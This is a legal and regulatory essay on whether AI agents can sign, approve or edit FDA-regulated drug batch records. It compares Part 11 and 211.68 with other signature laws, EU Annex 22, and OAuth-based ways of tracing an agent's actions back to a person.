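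The regulation uses "individual" throughout its provisions on signatures, and the word doesn't ordinarily include software. FDA's replies only confirm that reading. A firm with an agent could object that the replies aren't part of the regulation and that they addressed narrow questions, since FDA changed "person" to "individual" to exclude companies and the device in question was in effect a clock. Even without the replies, FDA would probably have to amend the definition before an agent could sign in its own name.

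### Signing on someone else's behalf

When someone at a drug firm is away, FDA lets a delegate sign for them under the delegate's own name, as with "X for Y" on paper. If the deputy head of quality releases the tablets while the head is on leave, the record should show that the deputy signed for the head.

In paper records, the closest equivalent to an agent applying someone's signature is a person using someone else's rubber stamp. One commenter suggested that when a device applies a signature, the system should verify that the owner authorised its use. FDA declined the suggestion. It understood the comment to refer to people who let others use their stamp, and called that practice inappropriate when the record "does not clearly show" that the owner didn't sign.

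FDA's answer also required the second person to sign his or her own name. An agent can't do this because it has no signature of its own that Part 11 would recognise, so the head of quality can pass her authority to sign to her deputy but not to software. A release labelled "signature of the head of quality, applied by release-agent-01" would therefore not meet the requirement, even if the firm argued that the record hides nothing.

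### What "authorized" allows

The best argument for agent signatures comes from FDA's definition of an electronic signature as data "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual". If the head of quality authorises software to put her mark on every batch that meets her criteria, she has arguably authorised each mark. FDA kept "authorized" when it rewrote the definition, and didn't explain the word in its replies about the definition.

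The rest of the sentence suggests a narrower meaning, because the individual authorises a symbol "to be the legally binding equivalent" of her handwriting. This most naturally means agreeing that a particular code and password will count as her signature, rather than letting others apply it later. Part 11 also defines a handwritten signature, which requires a "present intention to authenticate a writing". A head of quality who gave permission in March could not have had a present intention to authenticate a batch record that nobody opened until June. The definition of an electronic signature doesn't include that phrase, but a mark made without that intention is hardly equivalent to handwriting.

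Even on the generous reading, the signature would still have to satisfy the controls in section 11.200, and it would fail several of them:

- Only the genuine owner may use the signature, and FDA avoided any wording that might allow use with permission. The generous reading would allow almost exactly that.
- Even the lighter rule within a session calls for a component "only executable by" the signer, which a password no longer is once the agent can enter it.
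- An agent that releases batches overnight, outside the head of quality's session, would need to hold both her code and her password.
- Misuse must require at least two people to collaborate. Anyone who gained control of the agent could sign alone.

The firm could reply that the agent is a tool, not another user. When the head of quality clicks "sign", software already writes the entry or computes the digital signature, and nobody thinks the software signed. This is a fair point, and it suggests that "authorized" can safely cover an agent applying the signature, as long as the head of quality, not the agent, decides that the record should be signed.

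Suppose an agent assembles the files for six batches. The head of quality reads them, selects all six, and enters her code and password once. The software then attaches her signature to each. She has used her own signature on records she chose. FDA accepted something similar for laboratories, where an analyst may sign once for a group of tests if the record makes clear that the signature means he or she performed them all. That answer was about tests, so a careful firm would ask FDA before relying on it for batch releases.

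The word "adopted" doesn't help much either. If an agent marks a batch as released at 2 a.m. and the head of quality adopts the mark at 8 a.m., the batch has her signature only from 8 a.m., so any tablets that left the warehouse before then went out without a signature.

### Acting without signing

Where no predicate rule requires a signature, an agent can act on a record without signing it, as a computer does when it adds a time stamp. The agent can fill in a form, copy data or put a batch on hold.

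Part 11's access limits and authority checks refer to "individuals", but it makes more sense to read them as keeping out people who have no reason to use the system than as excluding all software. If they excluded all software, an agent couldn't open the deviation report through its own account. Laboratory instruments and scheduled jobs couldn't send data to these systems either, although FDA already accepts devices as data originators in clinical trials. FDA hasn't confirmed that the rules allow agents access, so the firm should at least record which person authorised the account.

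Approval requirements limit agents more seriously. FDA explained in 1997 that some rules ask for a full signature or initials, while others "implicitly call for some kind of signing" by requiring people to approve or endorse a record. Part 11 covers these implicit signings under the term "general signings". A firm therefore can't leave the signature off a form and let an agent approve the batch instead.

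If a firm has people sign records that no rule requires them to sign, Part 11 still governs those signatures. FDA reasoned that a record important enough to sign should show who signed it, when, and why.

### What each step of the batch requires

The table applies this to the tablet batch. The last column assumes that the firm has tested the agent for the task and that the audit trail names it correctly.

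| Step | Rule | What people must do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the master record | 211.186 | One person prepares and signs it, and a second checks and signs it independently | Draft the text |
| Issue the batch record | 211.188(a) | One person checks the copy, dates it and signs | Produce the copy |
| Weigh the active ingredient | 211.101(c), 211.188(b)(11) | Two people, or one if automated equipment does the weighing | Run the weighing, if a person checks it |
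| Test the tablets' weight | 211.194(a) | The tester and a second reviewer each sign or initial | Operate the balance, calculate, point out errors |
| Investigate the failed test | 211.192 | Investigate thoroughly and write down the conclusions | Gather evidence and draft the report |
| Release or reject the batch | 211.22, 211.192 | The quality unit reviews the records and decides | Assemble the file, list discrepancies, hold the batch |

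The master record is the strictest case because the second check has to be independent. If both people asked the same agent whether the text was right, their signatures would both be valid, but the text would arguably have been checked only once.

When FDA amended Part 211 in 2008, one commenter argued that nobody should have to sign for a batch record that a computer had issued. FDA disagreed in its reply (Federal Register, 2008). A person must verify that the system issued the correct records and that they are still accurate and complete, and may sign electronically.

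The deviation report has the loosest requirements. Section 211.192 requires a written record of the investigation, including the conclusions and follow-up, but not its author's signature. In most firms the investigator presumably signs because company procedure requires it. An agent could therefore file the report through its own account without breaking an FDA signature rule, but the quality unit would still have to make sure the investigation was thorough.

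Section 211.192 requires approval by the "quality control unit", which FDA's definitions describe as any person or organisational element that the firm designates. Designating an agent as part of the unit would not let it approve a batch for release, because an approval is a general signing, which requires an individual. Part 211 also requires everyone who performs an assigned function to have suitable education, training or experience, which suggests that FDA pictured the unit as a group of people. An agent can prepare the release decision, and it can hold a batch, since a hold neither approves nor rejects anything.

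### When a machine may replace one of two people

FDA has let machines do part of a two-person check since 1978. That year it wrote that a computerised system could replace the first person, leaving one person to verify that the system worked as intended, according to a commentary in the trade journal Spectroscopy. Firms kept asking what this meant for their records. In December 2007 FDA tried to settle the question with a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes that nobody is expected to oppose. It withdrew the rule in April 2008 after significant objections. After considering the comments, it issued the amendment in September.

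The result was section 211.68(c) in the eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*. It covers weighing or measuring ingredients, adding them to the batch, calculating yields, cleaning and maintaining major equipment, and carrying out significant steps in the batch record. Automated equipment can replace the person who would otherwise do this work if the firm follows the rest of 211.68, including routine checks under a written programme, and one person checks that "the equipment properly performed the operation".

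Several commenters wanted more. According to the Federal Register, they asked FDA to accept:

- a machine that checks a person's work, such as a scanner that reads bar codes to confirm that an operator has the right ingredient;
- a system that both performs a step and checks it;
- a fully automated system with real-time alarms and no human check;
- earlier validation of the software in place of a check on its actual performance.

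FDA refused all four, relying largely on its 1995 statement that computers malfunction and that no automated system can completely substitute for human oversight. It acknowledged that controls had become more sophisticated since then but thought the same considerations still applied. This is a judgement about reliability, so better technology could in principle change it. Until FDA changes its position, an agent can't serve as the second person who checks the operator's weighing, and one agent can't check another. A firm could still use an agent as an extra check in addition to the human checks.

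FDA was more flexible about how the person checks. They don't have to watch every ingredient go in or recalculate every yield by hand, and how often they check can depend on the system and its controls. FDA changed the wording of 211.68(c) because commenters had read the proposal as requiring more detailed checking than FDA intended.

One commenter thought the amendment would be stricter than FDA's existing policy on computers as "persons" in batch records, because that policy seemed to let firms automate supervision and checking as well as the work itself. FDA said this was a misreading. The policy only explains how a batch record can identify who was responsible when a computer is involved, and people still have to record the checks.

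FDA also left laboratory tests out of 211.68(c), though three commenters wanted them included. It reasoned that even with an automated instrument, a person typically starts the test and makes sure the right equipment is used and works properly. That person is the first of the two, and the reviewer is the second. An agent that chose the samples and started the instrument without an analyst would undermine this reasoning, because there would be no first person and nobody could honestly initial the record as the tester.

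### How far this reaches an AI agent

The text of 211.68 doesn't exclude a system that, like an agent, may take different steps each time. Paragraph (a) allows a firm to use computers that "will perform a function satisfactorily", and paragraph (b) bases the amount of checking on the system's complexity and reliability. This suggests that a firm may use a less predictable system but must check it more.

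Suppose the firm expects 500,000 tablets from the batch, and an agent reports an actual yield of 489,000, or 97.8%. The agent may have taken different steps from last time to get those figures, but the person checking can still compare them with the tablet counter and the master record, then do the division. Because the correct answer doesn't depend on which steps the agent took, it is reasonable to treat the agent as automated equipment under 211.68(c).

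An agent's explanation of why some tablets were too light is harder to check, because nobody has an answer to compare it with. Checking whether the agent "properly performed" the investigation means repeating much of it. In 2008 FDA described the checker's job as verifying that equipment reliably performs operations "in the intended manner". A firm can specify an intended manner for weighing powder, but for finding an unknown cause it can give an agent little more than a goal and some limits. In any case, investigations aren't among the five kinds of work.

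Some of the listed work falls between these two examples. An agent might adjust the tablet press during a run, and a person could compare each setting with the approved range. Checking only occasionally would be harder to justify. Periodic checks work for scales because a scale that was accurate on Monday will probably be accurate on Tuesday. An agent's good decisions on ten batches are weaker evidence about the eleventh, which may present a problem new to the agent, and the vendor may have changed the model in between. The firm would have to check every setting or restrict the agent to a small set of actions it had tested.

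The checker also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. One commenter described a liquid production line where the operator can rely only on what the equipment reports, and would confirm that the ingredients went in without errors or alarms. FDA insisted in the Federal Register that a person verify the step, but didn't say whether the absence of alarms would be enough. An agent's summary of its work would be worse evidence than an alarm log, because the agent writes the summary and may leave out a mistake.

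The precedent therefore covers an agent that does one of the five listed jobs, if a person can check the result against something independent. It doesn't cover an agent that reviews or approves. FDA hasn't publicly applied 211.68(c) to AI agents, so this is an interpretation of the regulation's text, not the agency's position.

### What FDA has published on AI since 2025

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the draft covers only models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft sets out seven steps, which start with defining the question and the model's exact role in answering it. The firm then plans and gathers evidence that the model can be trusted in that role.

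The amount of evidence needed depends on risk. According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the draft measures risk by how much the model contributes relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. For the tablet batch, an agent that drafts a report for someone to check against the original data would be lower risk than one whose output alone releases the tablets. This is a useful way to decide how much to test an agent, but it doesn't determine whose signature the record needs, because a credible output isn't an approval.

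The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to the FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. A firm can use the draft to gauge FDA's thinking but can't treat it as settled policy.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence throughout a drug's life cycle (FDA, 2026). In August, FDA asked for comments on a competency-based framework for regulating medical devices that use generative AI (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That proposal covers AI inside a product, not AI that keeps the manufacturer's records.

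Two planned documents are closer to the subject. In February 2026 FDA's drug centre put guidance on AI and machine learning in drug manufacturing on its agenda (Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). By July it had added a supplement on computer software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical trials (Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). FDA's existing guidance on software assurance applies only to devices, so the supplement could give drug firms their first detailed advice on testing an agent. But assurance is about whether software works, so the supplement may well not address signatures.

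It may also take a while, since the drug centre doesn't have to follow its 85-document agenda. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Searching for "SI" as well may help in finding the new documents, because an executive order now has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". FDA (2026) has renamed its collection of AI resources to match.

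None of these publications is known to address an agent that signs or approves a required record. FDA's April 2026 letter to Purolea concerns how people review AI output, which is a separate question. The 1997 text still governs signatures.

### The four arrangements

**1. The agent drafts and a person signs.** The rules allow this. Part 11 doesn't specify who or what must compose a record, and the investigator who signs the deviation report uses his or her own signature. The signature's stated meaning should be true, so "reviewed and approved" is safer than "written by" if the agent did the writing.

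**2. The agent works through its own account.** The rules allow this for work that nobody has to sign or approve, such as attaching test results or putting the batch on hold. The agent could also enter the correction to Novak's sample number. But Novak must still sign or initial the test as the person who performed it, and a second person must review the corrected record. Since FDA expects firms to attribute changes in laboratory data to a specific individual, the firm also needs a record of who is responsible for the account.

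**3. The agent uses someone else's credentials.** If the agent signs as Novak, it breaks the genuine-owner rule, even with her permission. That rule covers signatures, so it doesn't strictly apply if the agent only edits the record. But the audit trail still names the wrong actor, and FDA has repeatedly cited firms under 211.68(b) when people worked in someone else's login. A firm has no good defence for using this arrangement with required records.

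**4. The agent approves under a standing authorisation.** The rules don't allow an agent to release batches this way. The quality unit has to approve the records, approval counts as signing, and the head of quality can't sign for a batch that doesn't exist yet. She may give an agent standing permission to hold suspect batches, or to assemble files and recommend a decision, as long as she signs the releases herself. If the agent releases the tablets on its own, the firm has distributed a batch without the approval that 211.192 requires, and the tablets are adulterated.

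## How other signature laws treat machines

FDA reserves signatures and approvals for people, but lawmakers in other fields have taken different approaches to machines. Some of their laws would apply directly to the firm that makes the tablets, since it buys its ingredients by contract and may sell its products in Europe.

### Contracts that machines make

American contract law is the most permissive toward machines. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) as a model statute for states to adopt. Nearly every state has enacted it, often word for word, as the West Virginia Legislature did in *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to records without human review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even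 if no person was aware of the agents' actions.

Suppose the tablet firm has an agent that monitors its stocks and orders more of the active ingredient when they run low. The commissioners' comments describe almost the same case, a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock data fall within set limits. Both the order and the signature on it count as the owner's act. Section 9 attributes a record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the commissioners explained that this includes what the person's electronic agent does. They wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a record to the machine instead of to whoever operates or programs it.

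The commissioners reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The intention that a contract requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The commissioners assumed that such programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. An AI agent fits that assumption less well, but the argument largely holds because the firm still chose to use the agent and still receives what the agent orders.

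UETA's definition of a "person" includes corporations, so the supplier can send its invoice to the firm without finding out which employee set up the ordering agent. FDA removed the word "person" from its definition of an electronic signature.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent almost exactly as UETA does. It protects contracts that such agents make, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that the Act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. UETA doesn't fully settle this either, because section 9 leaves existing attribution law unchanged.

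The firm couldn't use these laws to let an agent release the tablets. UETA covers transactions between two or more people, and the firm decides on a release by itself. UETA also covers internal records related to a transaction, such as accounts, and the firm might argue that the batch record relates to a sale. Even if it does, a transaction under UETA remains subject to other law, and the commissioners left the effect of a signature to that law, here FDA's. They also cited with approval Part 11's requirement to link a signature to its record.

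The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, updates this approach (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", as AI agents usually do. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person didn't know about the particular action. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

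In UNCITRAL's guide, attribution means linking an output to a person rather than to the system itself. It doesn't involve checking which employee sent a message or deciding who is liable. The model law therefore attributes an agent's action to a person without showing who inside the firm authorised it.

If the agent orders 5,000 kg of the ingredient instead of 50, the order is still the firm's, because a surprising result doesn't undo attribution. Under an optional article, however, the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it. Under another article, which would suit FDA well, a party that breaks a rule of law can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

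### A seal for the firm and a signature for the person

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, only a natural person can be a "signatory". A company or other legal person instead creates an "electronic seal", which is data attached to a document to show where it came from and that nobody has altered it.

Under eIDAS, a "qualified" signature, the kind with the strictest technical requirements, is legally equivalent to a handwritten one, while a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. If a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, a qualified signature from its authorised representative is equally acceptable, but no provision in eIDAS lets a seal replace a person's signature.

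Cryptomathic says a qualified signature adds "proof of will". A company's seal, by contrast, can be used by several people or systems, for example on invoices that accounting software generates or on messages from a sensor. Cryptomathic sells signing technology, but its distinction between signatures and seals follows from the definitions in the regulation.

A seal like this would suit some agent actions. When lab-agent-02 puts the tablet batch on hold, the system could seal the entry, and an inspector could then verify that it came from the firm's system and hadn't been changed since. Leaving out an employee's name would also be more honest than recording the hold under Novak's, which would suggest that a person had considered it. The seal wouldn't be a signature under Part 11, but a hold doesn't need one.

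A seal identifies the firm, but nobody doubts that an entry in the firm's own batch record came from the firm. If several systems share the seal, it wouldn't distinguish the agent from a scheduled job that copies results. EU law requires anyone issuing qualified seal certificates to be able to identify the person who represented the company, where national courts or authorities need to know. But that person may be a company secretary who doesn't know the agent exists. To be useful in a batch record, the seal would have to identify the particular agent and lead to an employee who is responsible for it.

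The firm would have to design such a seal itself, because the European Union's eIDAS regulation does not cover signing and sealing services that a business uses only in a closed system for its internal procedures.

### Prescriptions that staff prepare and doctors sign

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) separates preparing a record from signing it more strictly than FDA does. Under its rules in the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), which cover controlled substances such as opioids, a practitioner's "agent" may enter the data, but only the practitioner may sign. The agent is a person, such as a nurse or receptionist, because the Controlled Substances Act defines "agent" that way.

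DEA worries about people who issue false prescriptions to get drugs. In DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023), the agency calls checking the practitioner's identity critical to the security of the system. Signing then takes five steps:

1. The practitioner opens a list of prescriptions for one patient, showing the drug, strength, quantity, directions and other details of each.
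2. The practitioner marks each prescription that is ready to sign.
3. With the details still on the screen, the software displays a statement that the next step is a legal signature.
4. The practitioner proves his or her identity with two of three things: something only he or she knows, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a device separate from the computer.
5. The software digitally signs the prescription and archives it.

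If anyone changes the key details after the second step, the practitioner has to review the prescription again. A change after signing cancels it.

The practitioner is responsible for a prescription that breaks the law even if an agent typed it. Practitioners may not let anyone else sign with their device or password, and those who fail to keep them secure can lose the registration needed to prescribe controlled substances. The software must also give practitioners a monthly log of every controlled substance prescription issued in their name. If they discover one they didn't sign, they must report it within one business day.

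Several of these controls would help with the tablet batch. If the agent that assembled the file edited the deviation report after the head of quality had marked the batch as ready, she would have to review the file again before signing. An agent with her stored password couldn't sign for her, because any two of the three factors include either a biometric or a separate device. Under Part 11, a code and a password are enough. Novak could also have noticed a correction she never made in a monthly log, which Part 11 doesn't require.

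The display would help less with a batch of tablets. A prescription fits on one screen, so the practitioner has at least had all of it in view. The file on a batch is far too long for that, and any summary on the signing screen might well come from the agent.

Some lawmakers want to let AI prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. After an initial period of review, the software renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled substances. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill would amend FDA's main statute and not the Controlled Substances Act, so it wouldn't by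 itself let software sign under DEA's rules. It does show how much a legislature would have to change, because it would redefine who counts as a practitioner rather than stretch the meaning of "signature".

### The Qualified Person in Europe

European drug manufacturing law goes further than FDA's by specifying who must decide whether to release a batch. Every licensed manufacturer needs at least one Qualified Person, with the scientific education and practical experience the law requires. Before a batch goes on sale, a Qualified Person must certify that the firm made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. In America the quality unit has this authority, and the firm decides which member of the unit signs. European regulators know the Qualified Person by name, and national authorities can suspend one who faces disciplinary proceedings.

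Under Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, the Qualified Person can leave most of the checking to trained colleagues or outside firms and rely on the manufacturer's quality system, as long as there is continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. The Qualified Person must still certify personally. Annex 11, the guideline on computerised systems, has said since 2011 that software recording a certification should let only Qualified Persons certify, identify which of them did so, and use an electronic signature. The 2025 draft would add the stricter identity check at signing that PIC/S has proposed.

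If the firm sold the tablets in Europe, its Qualified Person could accept a colleague's investigation of the underweight tablets without repeating it. An agent that gathered the evidence might be part of the quality system the Qualified Person relies on. The Qualified Person would then need a good reason to trust the agent, and European regulators are still working out what counts as a good reason.

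### Draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence

Annex 22 would be the EU's first manufacturing guideline specifically on AI. European and PIC/S inspectors drafted it together with the revised Annex 11 (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4*, 2025). The FDA took part as an observer (Drapeau, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, 2026).

The draft covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". Firms may use them for other work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

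Drapeau notes that the six-page draft never uses the word "agent", but the ban still covers an agent built on a language model. The agent couldn't release the tablets, because that directly affects product quality, or correct Novak's sample number, because that directly affects data integrity. Drafting the deviation report is harder to classify. The firm could call it non-critical because an investigator checks the text, but that label is questionable because the report helps decide whether patients get the tablets.

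For the models it allows, the draft lets a firm do less testing if the model only gives input to a person's decision. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the compliance consultant Bhandari, describes the conditions. The firm must write the person's responsibility into the description of what the model is for, monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. In some cases, someone may have to check every output. Bhandari thinks meeting the human review requirements is harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

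He gives an example from a client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A later review found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high. The client had trained the tool on data from a plant making sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool lowered its score. The records could have named every approver correctly without revealing the problem, which only appeared when someone compared several months of results.

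The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most firms have never measured how often their people make mistakes in that process. He argues that other parts of the draft would be hard to apply to a language model from an outside supplier, because the firm can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data and the supplier may change the model without the firm knowing.

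Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments, and in February it expected a final text by the end of the year. An EMA official told a conference in April that commenters strongly supported the general effort to modernise the guidelines, as reported by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. But according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, respondents also saw potential in generative AI and language models, and EMA is now reassessing its position on the draft's generative AI ban. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to discuss safeguards that might make these models acceptable, and the topics included accountability and human oversight. Europe isn't unusual in being undecided. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the drug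 industry's international federation, describes most national regulators as having published reflection papers and drafts for further discussion.

Drapeau thinks it matters little whether the ban survives, because a qualified person will have to make the final decision either way, and a signature can't be divided between a person and a model. He is right about the signature. But if EMA lifts the ban, agents could do much more of the work before signing, and the person signing would have to accept more of it without checking.

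### Why a contract is easier to assign than a judgement

Suppose release-agent-01 releases the tablets at 2 a.m. under a standing authorisation. The table shows what would follow if each of these laws, or a rule modelled on it, governed the release.

| Law | Whose act is the release? | Is it valid if nobody read the file? |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and the UNCITRAL model law | The firm's | Yes |
| eIDAS, with a seal | The firm's | The seal is valid, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the batch |
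| DEA's prescription rules | Nobody's until the practitioner signs | No, because the practitioner must have the details on screen and mark them ready |
| EU manufacturing rules | Nobody's until the Qualified Person certifies | Possibly, if the Qualified Person had good reason to rely on others' checks and then certified |

In a contract dispute, a court mainly needs to know which party has to deliver or pay. A company can do both, so tracing the order to the company is enough. People can also agree to a purchase in advance. If a buyer decides in March to pay up to a certain price for the ingredient, an order the agent places in June only carries out that decision. The head of quality can't decide on a release in advance, because someone still has to work out why these particular tablets were too light.

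Mistakes in a contract are also easier to correct. The supplier chose to deal with the firm's agent and can ask it to confirm a strange order, and money will usually repair any damage. Under UETA, an individual who mistypes an order to a machine can avoid being bound by it if the machine offered no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly and hasn't benefited. A patient who takes an underweight tablet, by contrast, never dealt with the agent and had no way to check its work.

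The biggest difference concerns what a person knew or intended. Contract law sometimes has to consider this too, for instance when a party's knowledge of the circumstances matters. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule for establishing what a party intended or knew when a machine acted for it, and one suggestion was to look at the system's design. The model law it adopted contains no such general rule. If trade lawyers found it hard to attribute knowledge to a machine's user, it is harder still for a quality approval, which is largely a claim that somebody knew the facts and judged them. A law can treat an order as the firm's without creating a falsehood, but treating the head of quality as having reviewed a file she never opened would make the record false, much like the Ranbaxy supervisor's signature for work he hadn't seen.

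Many batches, admittedly, need little judgement. When every result is comfortably within its limits and nothing went wrong, the release is much like the automatic purchase order, and a legislature could reasonably hold the firm responsible for it as a company. Regulators would lose the named individual they want for each batch, which may be acceptable if the agent makes fewer mistakes than a tired reviewer. But someone has to decide which batches are routine, and under a standing authorisation that would be the agent. The tablet batch, for example, would look routine once the agent had closed the deviation report.

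## How an agent's action can be traced back to a person

An inspector who finds that an agent changed the deviation report on the tablets will want to know which agent it was, who set it to work, and what that person had allowed it to do. An ordinary login doesn't show all of this because it holds only one name. Since 2025, engineers have proposed ways to record both the person and the agent, mostly by extending standards that firms already use for other software.

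The main standard for linking an agent's actions to a person is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Once the person logs in and agrees to the access, an authorisation server issues the program a token, a small file (usually digitally signed) that the program presents with each request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, firms that apply OAuth to agents unchanged get incomplete logs, because the agent either reuses the person's own token, so that the log shows only the person, or gets a broad, long-lived key, so that the log shows only the software.

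### An agent account with a named owner

An agent can't appear in a log under its own name until the firm gives it an account. Many firms create and close employee accounts using a standard called SCIM. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes a draft extension to SCIM that would give each agent an entry in the firm's directory, with its own permissions, group memberships and owners. South also wants an agent's identity to include its model and version.

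The agent then has to prove that the account is its own. A stored key is a poor way to do this because anyone who copies it can pose as the agent. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, instead issues short-lived credentials and replaces them automatically. It works only where the firm controls the computers the agent runs on, so an outside supplier's agent would need another method.

A named owner fixes one weakness of older service accounts, which could stay active after everyone who knew their purpose had left. But the owner is often not the person who instructs the agent. The head of laboratory systems might own lab-agent-02 while a dozen investigators use it. She decides whether the account should exist and what it may access, but she does not know who requested a particular change at 2:03, so that information has to come from the token.

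### Two agents and one deviation report

Suppose deviation report DR-118 still gives the failed sample as 17, although Novak has since corrected the test record to 11. An investigator, Brandt, asks deviation-agent-01 to update the report. That agent writes reports but does not handle laboratory data, so it passes that part of the job to lab-agent-02.

1. Brandt logs in, and the firm's authorisation server confirms who he is.
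2. He gives deviation-agent-01 its task. The server shows him what access the agent wants, he agrees, and the server issues the agent a token.
3. The agent asks the server for a narrower token for lab-agent-02.
4. lab-agent-02 reads the test record and asks to change the report. A gateway in front of the firm's systems checks its token each time.
5. The report system makes the change and adds an entry to the audit trail.

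The two tokens would look roughly like this (the example is invented, and real tokens use codes instead of plain words):

| Field | Token 5501, for deviation-agent-01 | Token 5502, for lab-agent-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub"), whose authority it is | Brandt | Brandt |
| Actor ("act"), who is using it | deviation-agent-01 | lab-agent-02, with deviation-agent-01 nested inside as the earlier actor |
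| Scope | Read the batch file, edit DR-118 | Read the test record, edit "failed sample" in DR-118 |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 14:15 |

The "act" field comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard. It lets the report system record the change as made by lab-agent-02 for Brandt. Without the field, the system would identify only Brandt, as it does when an agent works on borrowed credentials. FDA similarly told human delegates to sign on paper as "X for Y".

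Under the standard, a system decides whether to allow a request by looking at the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors in the nested field are there for information only, so naming deviation-agent-01 in token 5502 helps an inspector but doesn't restrict what the token allows. The scope does that, and the server should never make it wider than the previous token's scope.

Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent produce a token with narrower permissions without contacting a server. This is faster, but South points out that if Brandt withdraws his permission, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens that agents have already passed on. A drug firm has little reason to accept that risk to save a fraction of a second. The firm could also limit how many times a token can be used, as South suggests, so that token 5502 allows a single edit.

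### Linking the log entries

Several systems would each record part of what happened:

| Entry | Time | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:12 | Authorisation server | Brandt logged in with a password and a second factor |
| 2 | 14:01:40 | Authorisation server | Brandt allowed deviation-agent-01 to read the batch file and edit DR-118 (token 5501) |
| 3 | 14:03:05 | Authorisation server | deviation-agent-01 obtained token 5502 for lab-agent-02, using token 5501 |
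| 4 | 14:03:06 | Agent platform | lab-agent-02, on model version 4.1, received the instruction "Check which sample failed and correct the report" |
| 5 | 14:03:09 | Gateway | lab-agent-02 read Novak's test record, which gave sample 11 (token 5502) |
| 6 | 14:03:11 | Report system | lab-agent-02, for Brandt, changed "failed sample" from 17 to 11 (token 5502) |

An inspector would start at entry 6 and use the token numbers to work back to entry 2, where Brandt gave his permission. The ordinary audit trail for DR-118 might contain only entry 6.

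To make tampering visible, the firm can link the entries with hashes. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function, the system stores with each entry

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. Take a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 17, 11 and 40 give the hashes 17, 62 and 32. If someone later changes the 11 to a 10, the last two hashes should be 61 and 29, and they no longer match the stored ones.

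An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it to hide the change. The firm therefore needs to keep a recent hash where the administrator can't reach it, for example with another department. Even then, checking the hashes only detects later changes, so an entry that was false when the system wrote it will still pass.

### How far the standards have got

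In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which South co-wrote, proposed extending OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect, so that people could delegate authority to agents by token. It also suggested letting a person set a policy in one place for all their agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) later specified standard fields for an agent's identity, the chain of delegation, and attestation, which is evidence that the agent is running the software it is supposed to run.

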